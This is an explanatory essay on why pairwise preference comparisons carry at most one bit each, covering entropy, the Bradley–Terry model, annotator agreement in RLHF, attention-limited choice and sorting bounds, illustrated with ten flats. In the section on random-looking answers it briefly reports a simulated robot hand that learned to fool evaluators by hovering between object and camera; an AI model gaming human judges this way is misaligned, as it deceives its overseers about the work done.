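# Why pairwise comparisons reveal preferences slowly

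## Preferences, comparison questions and bits

A pairwise comparison is a question about which of two options a person prefers. Psychologists have used such questions since at least 1927, when L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, a model for converting many such choices into measurements on a scale. Market researchers use comparisons to learn which products people like, though Jamieson and Nowak (2011) observe in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that the time and expense of collecting them often keep these studies small. Voting theorists study how to recover a voter's whole ranking from comparisons, and designers of recommender systems use them to learn a user's tastes. Wang, Sun and Li note in *Preference is More than Comparisons* that such personalisation algorithms remain inefficient when people give little feedback.

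Comparisons have also become a standard way of training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns its objective from people's judgements instead of from a formula a designer wrote in advance. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues count comparisons and rankings among the most common forms of this feedback. A person might choose between two replies from a language model or, as Merker, Walker and Bobu describe in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), between two paths a robot arm could take to carry a cup of coffee.

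The usual reason for asking people to compare things is that they find it easier than giving numbers. Hardly anyone thinks "I like this film 0.4 much", an example from *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), but people ordinarily think of preferring one film to another. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this belief in seven experiments with 100 people each. They randomly assigned participants either to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to pick the larger of two quantities. In all seven tasks, the people who compared finished sooner. They also made fewer errors than the other group, whose numbers the researchers converted into comparisons. For the city distances, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers. Five of the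 tasks had correct answers, but the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating image search results, were closer to matters of taste. The researchers counted disagreement between people as error in those two tasks, and the gap was much smaller, with rates of 29% for direct comparisons and 31% for converted numbers on the taglines.

In studies that asked participants for their impressions, comparisons had a modest advantage. Users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found comparisons, with the help of an "about equal" button, slightly but consistently easier than answering on a scale. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) were slightly faster when comparing and called it more natural.

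Kaufmann and colleagues also note that each comparison, though easy, conveys relatively little information, so a questioner usually has to collect many. The explanation draws on choice theory and information theory.

### Ten flats

Suppose a person is looking for a home and has ten flats to choose from.

| Flat | Monthly rent (£) | Commute (minutes) | Size (m²) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 50 | 45 | quiet |
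| B | 1,150 | 15 | 38 | loud |
| C | 950 | 35 | 42 | moderate |
| D | 1,300 | 20 | 60 | quiet |
| E | 780 | 55 | 36 | moderate |
| F | 1,050 | 25 | 48 | loud |
| G | 1,200 | 30 | 65 | moderate |
| H | 900 | 40 | 50 | loud |
| I | 1,000 | 45 | 58 | quiet |
| J | 1,250 | 10 | 40 | moderate |

For any two flats in the list, each is better than the other on at least one of the four counts, so choosing between them means giving something up.

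The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. This person, for example, likes flat I better than flat H. Her preference ordering ranks all ten flats from most to least liked. Such a ranking exists only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two flats, she either prefers one or likes both equally. Transitive means that if she likes I at least as much as H, and H at least as much as B, then she likes I at least as much as B.

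Real people's preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity. She may never have compared D with G, or she may be unable to weigh a quiet street against a short commute. In a well-known example against transitivity, each of 1,000 cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, but the drinker clearly prefers the unsugared cup to the sweetest. The argument about bits usually assumes completeness and transitivity. Without transitivity, she would only need to answer more questions, because her answers about I and H and about H and B would no longer show whether she prefers I or B.

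Utility represents the ordering by giving each flat a number, with higher numbers for flats she likes more. If only the order matters, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to utilities of 300, 2 and 1. The gaps between the numbers are meaningful only with a further assumption about them. A questioner could in principle ask her for the numbers directly, but *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a paper on combining the preferences of many voters, treats this as typically too much to ask and uses comparisons instead.

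Elicitation means finding out a person's preferences by asking questions. In each round of elicitation, the questioner, who may be a letting agent or a computer program, asks one or more questions, reads the answers and decides what to ask next. An agent who puts all 45 pairs of flats into a single questionnaire collects 45 answers in one round. In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024), the user answers one comparison per round.

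*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a routine for finding the option a voter likes least, which also works one question at a time. The voter compares two options, then compares the one they like less with the next option on the list, and so on to the end. For ten flats, this takes nine comparisons and nine rounds, because each question depends on the previous answer. Elicitation can therefore be slow because it takes many answers or many rounds, and the argument about bits concerns the number of answers.

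### From utilities to choices

People do not always choose the option with the higher utility. They overlook things, and a close call can go either way. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference in utility. For flats I and H, with utilities u(I) and u(H), it reads:

P(person chooses I over H) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(I) − u(H)))

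If flat I has a utility of 2 and flat H has a utility of 1, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the person chooses flat I 73% of the time and flat H 27%. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to every utility changes none of these percentages. A larger difference makes the choice more predictable, so the size of a difference has a meaning that it lacked in the bare ordering. Thurstone's model uses the same idea, but its random variation follows a bell curve instead of the logistic function.

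Whether the 27% are mistakes depends on what the utilities represent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the evaluation a person would reach after processing all the relevant information and the answer they give with limited attention. If the utilities represent this person's fully informed evaluation, choosing flat H is an error, and the error rate for the pair is 27%.

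Researchers mostly use the model to infer utilities from observed choices, by looking for the utilities that make those choices most probable. AI developers do the same when they build a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score a system's behaviour. They adjust its scores until the Bradley–Terry formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

### Bits and entropy

The questioner learns more from a choice that was harder to predict. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. With base 2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so learning how it landed gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Learning which of eight equally likely possibilities is true gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three yes/no questions are enough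 to find out if each one halves the remaining possibilities, from eight to four, then to two, then to one.

We learn the most from a yes-or-no question when it splits equally likely possibilities in half. If eight flats are equally likely to be a person's favourite, asking "is it one of these four?" rules out four of them. A pairwise comparison mentions only two flats, and may divide the possibilities much less evenly.

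Entropy extends the measure to outcomes that are not equally likely. An outcome with probability p brings log₂(1/p) bits when it occurs, so a rare outcome brings more than a common one. Entropy is the average over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Heads gives 0.15 bits of information and tails gives 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. An observer learns less from this coin because they can usually guess the result before it lands. Likewise, if a questioner is already 90% sure that the person will choose flat I over flat H, the answer will give at most 0.47 bits on average.

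Entropy measures uncertainty about the person's preferences as well as about their answers. The questioner starts out unsure how the person ranks the flats, and the entropy of that ranking is the average number of bits needed to learn it.

### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting slow progress from comparisons is short:

1. An answer to a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit on average.
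2. A person's preferences take many bits to specify.
3. The questioner needs all of those bits.

Therefore the questioner needs many answers.

If one answer carries at most one bit, twenty answers carry at most twenty bits, so a questioner who needs more than that has to ask more questions.

Premise 1 is a theorem. It holds for any person and any choice of questions, as long as the answer only picks one of two options. The limit applies to the average, so a single surprising answer can provide more than one bit, as tails did with the lopsided coin. Jamieson and Nowak rely on the limit in their work on rankings, and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to the preference labels used to train AI systems. Numerical scores have a higher limit. Shah and colleagues mention a score with 100 possible values, which could in principle carry up to 6.6 bits, although people's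 scores are also noisier.

Whether preferences take many bits to specify, as premise 2 claims, depends on which preferences are possible and how probable each one is. Ten flats can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, leaving ties aside, and specifying one ranking takes about 22 bits if all are equally likely, which they seldom are. A questioner who learns that the person cares only about rent can read the whole ranking off the table. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) deals with a milder restriction, under which the options lie along a line and a person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. The number of comparisons needed then grows only in proportion to the number of options, which is slower than for unrestricted preferences.

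Premise 3 depends on what the questioner wants the answers for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she prefers to all the rest, so she has no need to rank the other four. Similarly, the person with ten flats needs to know only her favourite if she intends to rent just one. If all ten are equally likely to be her favourite, identifying it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whereas ranking all ten takes about 22. Developers of a language model need more than a ranking of any fixed list, because they want a reward model to score replies that no judge has seen.

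An example from Jamieson and Nowak challenges premises 2 and 3 together. An optician choosing among millions of possible prescriptions shows the patient one candidate after another, asks whether each is better or worse, and finds an accurate prescription after a handful of answers. Telling a million equally likely prescriptions apart would take about 20 bits, and so at least 20 answers. Jamieson and Nowak attribute the optician's success to an understanding of how prescriptions relate to one another. Each answer still gives at most one bit, so that understanding can reduce the count below 20 only if it makes most prescriptions improbable before the first question, which undermines premise 2, or if a nearly right lens serves the patient well enough, which makes premise 3 false.

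## Why one answer carries at most one bit, and usually less

A question about two flats is useful to the extent that the answer reduces the questioner's uncertainty about the person's preferences. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits, so a natural measure of the question's usefulness is the reduction in entropy, averaged over the answers the person might give. This average is called the question's information gain, or the mutual information between the preferences and the answer. It never exceeds one bit for a question with two possible answers.

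### The proof

Imagine that a letting agent wants to know two things: how the person ranks the flats, and how she will answer a question that the agent has yet to ask. The agent could learn the ranking first and then whatever is still uncertain about the answer, since people slip. Or the agent could hear the answer first and then learn the rest of the ranking. Both routes end with the same knowledge, so the uncertainty they remove must add up to the same total:

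entropy(preferences) + entropy(answer given preferences) = entropy(answer) + entropy(preferences given answer)

Each "given" term is an average. The entropy of the preferences given the answer, for example, averages what remains uncertain after either answer, with the likelier answer counting for more. Rearranging the equation produces two expressions for the information gain:

information gain = entropy(preferences) − entropy(preferences given answer)

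information gain = entropy(answer) − entropy(answer given preferences)

The upper line is the definition of information gain, and the limit follows from the lower line because entropy is never negative. Entropy is an average of terms log₂(1/p), each of which is at least 0 because a probability p is at most 1. The information gain therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the answer.

An answer with two outcomes has an entropy of at most one bit. If the outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) and log₂(1/(1 − p)), weighted by p and 1 − p. A logarithm curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. With the same weights, the average of 1/p and 1/(1 − p) is 1 + 1 = 2, so the entropy is at most log₂ 2, or one bit. It reaches this maximum only when p is one half.

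The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, transitive preferences, or honest answers. An "about equal" button would raise the limit to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

The same limit applies to each answer in a series of questions. With only flats D, G and J to rank, if all six rankings are equally likely, the ranking has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Asking about D and G leaves three rankings whichever way the person answers, so the agent gains exactly one bit. Suppose she prefers D. One of the three remaining rankings puts G above J and two put J above G, so asking about G and J gains the agent 0.92 bits on average. If she prefers G, the ranking is complete. If she prefers J, which happens two times in three, the agent still has to ask about D and J and gains one more bit, which adds 0.67 bits on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.92 + 0.67 bits, which equals the original 2.58 apart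 from rounding.

This sum is an instance of the chain rule for information:

gain from n answers = gain from answer 1 + gain from answer 2 given answer 1 + … + gain from answer n given all earlier answers

Each answer yields at most one bit, because the proof applies again to whatever uncertainty remains after the earlier answers, so n answers yield at most n bits. The limit holds even when each question is chosen based on earlier answers. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing explains that the choice of the next question depends only on those answers and perhaps on chance, so it adds no information about the person.

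Later computation cannot add information that the answers lacked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies this point to a reward function that an AI system constructs from a designer's choices. The choice data must contain at least as many bits as the mutual information between that function and the designer's true one. If the choices are the system's only source, a reward function that captures 10,000 bits about what the designer wants requires at least 10,000 two-way choices. The paper also argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits.

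### Surprising answers

An unlikely answer can carry far more than one bit, as tails did with the lopsided coin. Suppose the person has complained about noise all morning, and the agent thinks there is only a 5% chance that she will choose flat F, which is loud, over flat I, which is quiet. If she chooses F, her answer carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

But the agent has to ask before it knows which answer will come. The expected answer, with its 95% probability, carries only 0.07 bits, so the average over both answers is 0.05 × 4.3 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits. Over twenty such questions, the agent can expect one surprising answer and nineteen unsurprising ones, which together carry about 5.7 bits. Twenty evenly balanced questions could provide twenty bits. The agent can't arrange to get only surprising answers, because an answer it could predict would not be surprising.

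### What errors cost

The information gained from an answer is the entropy of the answer minus its entropy given the person's preferences. An answer can therefore carry less than one bit for two reasons. The first term is below one bit when the questioner can partly predict the answer. The second term is above zero when even someone who knew the person's preferences perfectly could not be sure what she would answer, because she is careless or in a hurry.

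For a question on which the questioner has no idea which option the person prefers, the first term is one bit. The error rate then determines the rest:

| Error rate | Entropy of the answer | Entropy given the preferences | Information gain | Answers per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | none suffice |

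One wrong answer in ten removes nearly half the information because the questioner does not know which answers are wrong. Identifying the wrong ones in a long series would take 0.47 bits per answer, which is exactly the amount lost.

The agent also learns less from a surprising answer when the person makes errors, because the answer may be a mistake. In the earlier example, the agent is 95% sure that the person prefers flat I to flat F. If her error rate is 10%, she chooses F with a probability of 14%, mostly by mistake. If she does choose F, the agent should still think it 68% likely that she prefers I, so its uncertainty about this pair rises from 0.29 bits to 0.91. If she chooses I, the uncertainty falls to 0.05 bits. The expected gain over both answers is only 0.12 bits.

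Repeating a question helps, but less each time. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the first answer to a balanced question provides 0.53 bits and the second adds only 0.21, because the agent can partly predict it from the first. In practice the second answer may add even less, since a person who remembers her first answer may repeat it.

The Bradley–Terry model links the person's error rate to her utilities. If two flats differ in utility by 1, the person picks the worse one 27% of the time, and her answer gives an agent that has no idea which is better 0.16 bits. At a difference of 2 the gain is 0.47 bits, and at 3 it is 0.72. The most useful comparison is therefore one the person finds easy and the agent cannot predict. Merker and colleagues have their robot choose the question with the highest mutual information, which favours such comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning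 from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) instead use Fisher information, which measures how much one more answer sharpens an estimate that is already roughly right. They too conclude that a comparison contributes little when its outcome is almost certain.

### From agreement to bits

Error rates are hard to estimate for questions of taste because nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. Researchers usually report how often two evaluators choose the same option instead. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects these figures from three papers published between 2020 and 2022, with agreement rates from 63% to 77%. Two people who chose by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so these rates are only 13 to 27 percentage points above chance.

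A simple model converts agreement into errors. Suppose that each pair has an option that both evaluators would prefer on reflection, that each evaluator names the other option with probability e, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% implies an error rate e of about 25%, and agreement of 77% implies about 13%. At these error rates, a balanced question gives between 0.20 and 0.44 bits, so a developer would need roughly two to five answers to learn as much as one error-free answer could provide.

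*TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among its human annotators on 300 pairs of model replies, just above this range.

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per balanced question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, lowest | 63% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Casper and colleagues, highest | 77% | 13% | 0.44 |
| *TaP* | almost 80% | 11% | 0.49 |

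These conversions are rough, and their assumptions can fail in both directions. Some of Casper and colleagues' figures compare evaluators with the researchers who hired them. If the researchers were always right, every disagreement would be the evaluator's mistake, and 63% agreement would mean a 37% error rate and only 0.05 bits. Shared mistakes have a similar effect, because two evaluators who are both misled by a confident tone will agree while both are wrong. In *TaP*, language model annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. That could mean that they are reliable or that they make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

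Agreement rates also depend on which pairs people are asked to compare. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to compare long research reports written by AI systems. They filtered out weak reports and kept only the two best for each query, which made the choices harder than they would have been with random pairs. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, independent annotators agreed on only 59% of 154 pairs, though the two-outcome formula does not apply because they could also declare a tie. When people did pick a winner, an automated judge in the same study agreed with them 87% of the time if its scores for the two versions were at least ten points apart, but only 47% of the time if they were less than two points apart.

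Lv and colleagues dealt with disagreement by asking at least three experts about every pair and taking the majority view. Suppose that three experts each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong only about 3% of the time, and its verdict on a balanced pair carries 0.82 bits. That works out to 0.27 bits per answer, about half the 0.53 bits that a single expert's answer on a new balanced pair would provide.

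### Taste or error

A more serious problem with the conversion is that two people can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose the person choosing a flat wants quiet above all, her friend wants a short commute, and both answer every question without error. If they agree on half the pairs, the formula gives an error rate of 50% and zero bits per answer, even though every answer may carry a full bit about the person who gave it.

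Disagreements of this kind are common in the data used to train language models. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts samples of disagreements from two datasets by cause. Often the annotators had different tastes in format or style, or differed over how a model should word a refusal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "noise" for disagreement caused by inattention, unclear instructions and similar faults. Where a task calls on people's beliefs and experience, it treats their disagreement as a signal worth recording. The two kinds are hard to tell apart from the choices alone, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds low confidence as another possible cause. Its dataset therefore also records how annotators read the options, including which passages they skip or reread.

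Whether differences in taste reduce the information in an answer depends on whose preferences the questioner wants to learn. The letting agent wants to know about one client, so her friend's opinions are irrelevant. A developer who fits one reward model to the choices of hundreds of people is estimating something like a typical preference, so an individual's unusual taste has the same effect as an error. Casper and colleagues object to this practice because it lets the majority win and may disadvantage under-represented groups. Liu and colleagues ask what the target should be: an average utility, one for each subgroup, or one for each person. The number of bits an answer carries is undefined until the developer chooses a target.

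Asking one person the same question twice gives a cleaner estimate of her error rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past queries, where one reply drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers left the slight preferences out when training and testing their model because they found them so unstable.

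If every changed answer were a slip between two options, 68% consistency would correspond to an error rate of 20% and to 0.28 bits per balanced question. That is within the range calculated from disagreements between people, which suggests that differences in taste don't fully explain the low agreement rates. The evidence is thin because it comes from only ten people and 75 pairs. The error rate may be too high, since answering "about the same" the second time counted as a change and some participants may really have changed their minds over the three days. It may also miss some errors, because a person who misreads a reply the same way twice looks consistent.

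Another check is whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), between 83% and 89% of each evaluator's choices matched the ranking that those same choices implied. These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear, because each evaluator judged 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts. A typical text therefore appeared in fewer than three comparisons, and with so few comparisons per text, it is easier to find a ranking that matches most of the choices. The evaluators did significantly better than the study's baseline in 34 of 45 conditions.

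Some people have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) borrows the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives only because the task demands one. Such answers tend to change when the question is repeated, and the paper recommends excluding them or giving them less weight. It distinguishes non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot and from answers caused by badly designed questions. In all three cases, a researcher sees a choice of one option over another.

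### Random-looking answers

A near-even split of answers is especially hard to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model it means that the two options have almost the same utility. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, which appeared in July 2026, Xing argues that it can also mean that people have not noticed an important difference. The paper adds two terms to the model:

P(person chooses the first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(default + attention × difference))

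The difference is the gap in utility between the two options as the person would judge them if fully informed. The attention multiplier, which is zero or more, scales that gap by how much of it affects her choice. The default covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as the order of the options or a familiar layout. With full attention (a multiplier of 1) and no default, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort. Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by this theory and does not claim to derive it in general.

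If attention is zero and there is no default, the person chooses each option half the time whatever her preferences are. Her answer has the maximum entropy of one bit, but its entropy given her preferences is also one bit, so the information gain is zero. Casper and colleagues describe a case close to this extreme. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by having people judge flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because the evaluators could not distinguish this from a real grasp.

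When attention is low but not zero, the information in an answer is roughly proportional to the square of the attention. Suppose two flats differ in utility by 1 and the agent does not know which is better. The person's answer gives the agent 0.16 bits at full attention, 0.044 bits at half attention and 0.011 bits at a quarter.

A pair can therefore be hard to choose between because the options are about equally good or because the person overlooks a difference that matters to her. Flats H and I could be hard for either reason. Flat H is £100 a month cheaper and five minutes nearer to work, while flat I has eight more square metres, and a person might find these advantages about equal. But flat H is loud and flat I is quiet. If she skims past the noise column, she may choose almost at random, even though she would strongly prefer flat I after a night in each. An agent who sees only her inconsistent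 answers would conclude that she hardly cares which flat she gets.

More answers of the same kind do not tell the agent which explanation is right, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and difference. A large difference with little attention can produce the same percentages as a small difference with full attention. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021) met the same ambiguity in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, when modelling how people choose between hearing-aid settings. In their model, doubling the randomness in a user's answers has the same effect as halving the user's sensitivity to the settings, so they fixed the randomness and estimated only the sensitivity. This works for predicting choices, but it does not establish whether a user who seems indifferent would care about the settings after listening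 more carefully.

Low attention also multiplies the number of answers needed to settle even one pair. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of independent answers any method needs to identify the better option. For a utility difference of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, the bound is 4 answers with full attention, 14 with half attention and 325 with a tenth.

Uneven attention can also make a fitted model rank options wrongly, even when most answers on every pair are right. One of Xing's examples has three options with true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. People can choose the best option over each of the others 60% of the time, but the middle option over the worst 88% of the time, because that difference is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these choices ranks the middle option first. The middle option scores far above the worst because it wins 88% of their comparisons,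 while the best option scores lower because it wins only 60% of its own. More data of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty but leave the ranking wrong.

Xing looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The results differed from what any single set of scores would predict by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling people with different tastes and prompts could produce the same pattern, so the votes are consistent with uneven attention but don't show that it caused the misfit.

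Testing the account directly requires knowing the true difference between the options, which is rarely possible with preferences. Xing therefore used an earlier perception experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the size of every difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, roughly what a balanced question gives at an error rate of 18%. It carried 0.0001 bits about how much closer that bar was, because the experiment was designed so that large and small differences favoured each bar equally often, and a person's pick therefore revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference.

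Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer one bar was to the target than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This is consistent with the one-bit limit, which applies to the choice alone, because response time is a second observation. The same difference affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive participant's. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, but the data cannot show whether looking influenced the choice or whether people looked longer at the bar they were already starting to choose.

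The perceptual task had a correct answer, and Xing warns against treating it as a direct test of preference judgements. A person who hesitates between flats H and I may be struggling with a close decision, or she may be reading the table properly for the first time.

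## How many comparisons a full set of preferences requires

The argument's second premise is that a person's preferences take many bits to specify. One way to test this is to count the sets of preferences she could have. If N sets are possible and she answers without error, no method of asking pairwise comparisons is guaranteed to identify hers in fewer than log₂ N questions.

The answers to h questions can come out in 2^h ways. If 2^h is smaller than N, at least two sets of preferences lead to the same answers, and the questioner cannot tell which of them she has. Flats D, G and J can need a third question because they have six possible rankings, and two answers can come out in only four ways. Computer scientists usually draw this as a branching tree, as in *Sorting as Gradient Flow on the Permutohedron* (2025), where each fork is a question and each tip is a ranking. *An information theoretic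 necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) derives the same minimum number of questions from the fact that each answer gives at most one bit of information.

The counting bound applies to the worst case, so it holds however likely each ranking is. A letting agent who guesses well may finish early with some clients, but at least one possible client will have to answer log₂ N or more questions.

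### Sorting the flats

Ten flats can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Telling these rankings apart takes 21.8 bits, and each comparison gives at most one bit, so a full ranking needs at least 22 comparisons. The minimum per flat rises with the length of the list, from about 2.2 comparisons for ten flats to 8.5 for a thousand.

| Options | Pairs | Minimum by counting | Merge sort, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
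| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 | 8,977 |

Ranking options by comparing them is the same task as sorting a list, and the last column is for merge sort, a standard sorting method. Merge sort splits the ten flats into two groups of five, ranks each group, and then combines the two rankings. To combine them, the agent asks the person which of the two groups' top flats she prefers. Her choice goes next on the final list, and the agent repeats the question with the flats that are now on top. Each answer places one flat and the last flat needs no question, so combining takes at most nine questions. Ranking each group of five the same way takes at most eight, so the full ranking takes at most 8 + 8 + 9 = 25 questions.

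Stober and Weiß (2022) explain in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that the Ford–Johnson algorithm of 1959 matches the counting minimum exactly for lists of up to 11 items, so 22 questions are enough to rank ten flats. Twelve items need 30 questions, although the counting minimum is 29. Twenty-nine answers have 537 million possible outcomes, which is more than the 479 million rankings, but no choice of questions divides the rankings evenly enough for 29 to suffice. Stober and Weiß ran an exhaustive computer search and found that 16, 17 and 18 items also need exactly one question more than the counting minimum.

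Sorting takes fewer questions because transitivity lets the agent infer some answers from others. But the agent can't infer how she orders two flats that are next to each other in her ranking, and so must ask about every neighbouring pair directly. Since any two flats might be neighbours, a questionnaire fixed in advance must include all 45 pairs to guarantee a full ranking.

Choosing the pairs at random fails for the same reason, as Ailon (2012) points out in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*. A random selection settles the ranking only if it contains all nine neighbouring pairs. The chance of this is 31% with 40 of the 45 pairs, and about 1 in 1,800 with 22 pairs. Those 22 would be enough for an agent who chose each question after hearing the previous answer.

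### Options along a line

Most of those 3.6 million rankings would match few people's preferences. Preferences usually follow some pattern, which leaves fewer possible rankings to distinguish between.

Suppose the person cares only about size and has single-peaked preferences, which decline on either side of an ideal size. From smallest to largest, the flats are E, B, J, C, A, F, H, I, D and G. Her least favourite flat must be at one end, either E or G. Once the agent removes that flat, the next least favourite must be at one end of what remains. With two possibilities at each of nine steps, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible rankings, or 9 bits. Nine questions are also enough, because the agent can keep asking which of the two end flats she likes less.

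In *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, Vincent Conitzer finds the favourite first instead. The agent starts by asking whether she prefers A or F, the neighbours in the middle of the line. If she prefers F, her favourite must be F or something larger. The agent then asks about I and D in the upper half, and continues until one flat is left, which takes at most four questions. Suppose it is H. Her second choice must be one of H's neighbours, F or I, so one question settles it. The agent works outwards in this way until one side of the line runs out, at which point the order of the remaining flats is already determined.

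The method takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions for m options, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 12 questions for ten flats, 105 for a hundred options and 1,008 for a thousand. Asking about the ends would take three fewer questions than the 12 for ten flats, but with this method a person whose favourite is the smallest flat would finish after four.

Knowing the options' exact positions can reduce the count much further. If the person always prefers the flat closer to her ideal size, choosing H (50 m²) over I (58 m²) shows that her ideal is below their midpoint of 54 m². The agent can then tell without asking that she prefers H to D (60 m²). The 45 pairs have at most 45 midpoints, which divide the line into at most 46 stretches, each with its own ranking. The agent can find the stretch containing her ideal in six questions by repeatedly halving the list of midpoints. For m options,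 Conitzer proves that 2⌈log₂ m⌉ questions are enough, or 20 for a thousand options.

This saving requires people to dislike deviations from their ideal equally in both directions, which they may not do. One of Conitzer's examples is a voter who wants the largest possible budget up to 500 and prefers any budget below that limit to any above it. This voter's preferences are single-peaked, but distance from the ideal does not determine the ranking.

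If the agent doesn't know which line the options lie on, one other person's full ranking is enough to limit the number of questions to at most 4m − 6 for m options. This helps with long lists: a hundred options take at most 394 questions instead of at least 525. For ten flats the limit is 34, which is worse than ordinary sorting.

A small departure from the pattern can mislead these methods. Suppose the person wants the smallest flat possible, except that she likes F slightly more than A because it is near her sister. The agent happens to ask about A and F first. She chooses F, so the agent looks for her favourite among the larger flats and settles on F. It then ranks E, her real favourite, sixth, and gets 14 of the 45 pairs wrong. Conitzer describes a similar failure with a left-wing voter who has a friend among the right-wing candidates. His remedy is to check the finished ranking by asking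 about each neighbouring pair, and to fall back on ordinary sorting if an answer contradicts it. The check takes another m − 1 questions, which cancels most of the benefit of knowing exact positions.

### Options in several dimensions

The flats differ in rent, commute, size and noise, so a single line cannot represent them for someone who cares about all four. Dey's *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2016) extends single-peaked preferences from lines to trees, where the number of questions depends on features of the tree such as its number of leaves. Jamieson and Nowak instead treat each option as a point in d-dimensional space. The questioner knows where the options are. The person has an ideal point in the same space and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Their model also covers someone who adds up weighted scores, for whom a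 lower rent is always better.

In two dimensions, the points equally far from two flats form a straight line, and her answer shows which side of the line her ideal point is on. In more dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface. The boundaries for all 45 pairs cut the space into cells, and every ideal point within a cell produces the same ranking. Counting the possible rankings therefore means counting cells. If Q(n, d) is the number of cells for n options in d dimensions, then:

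Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1)

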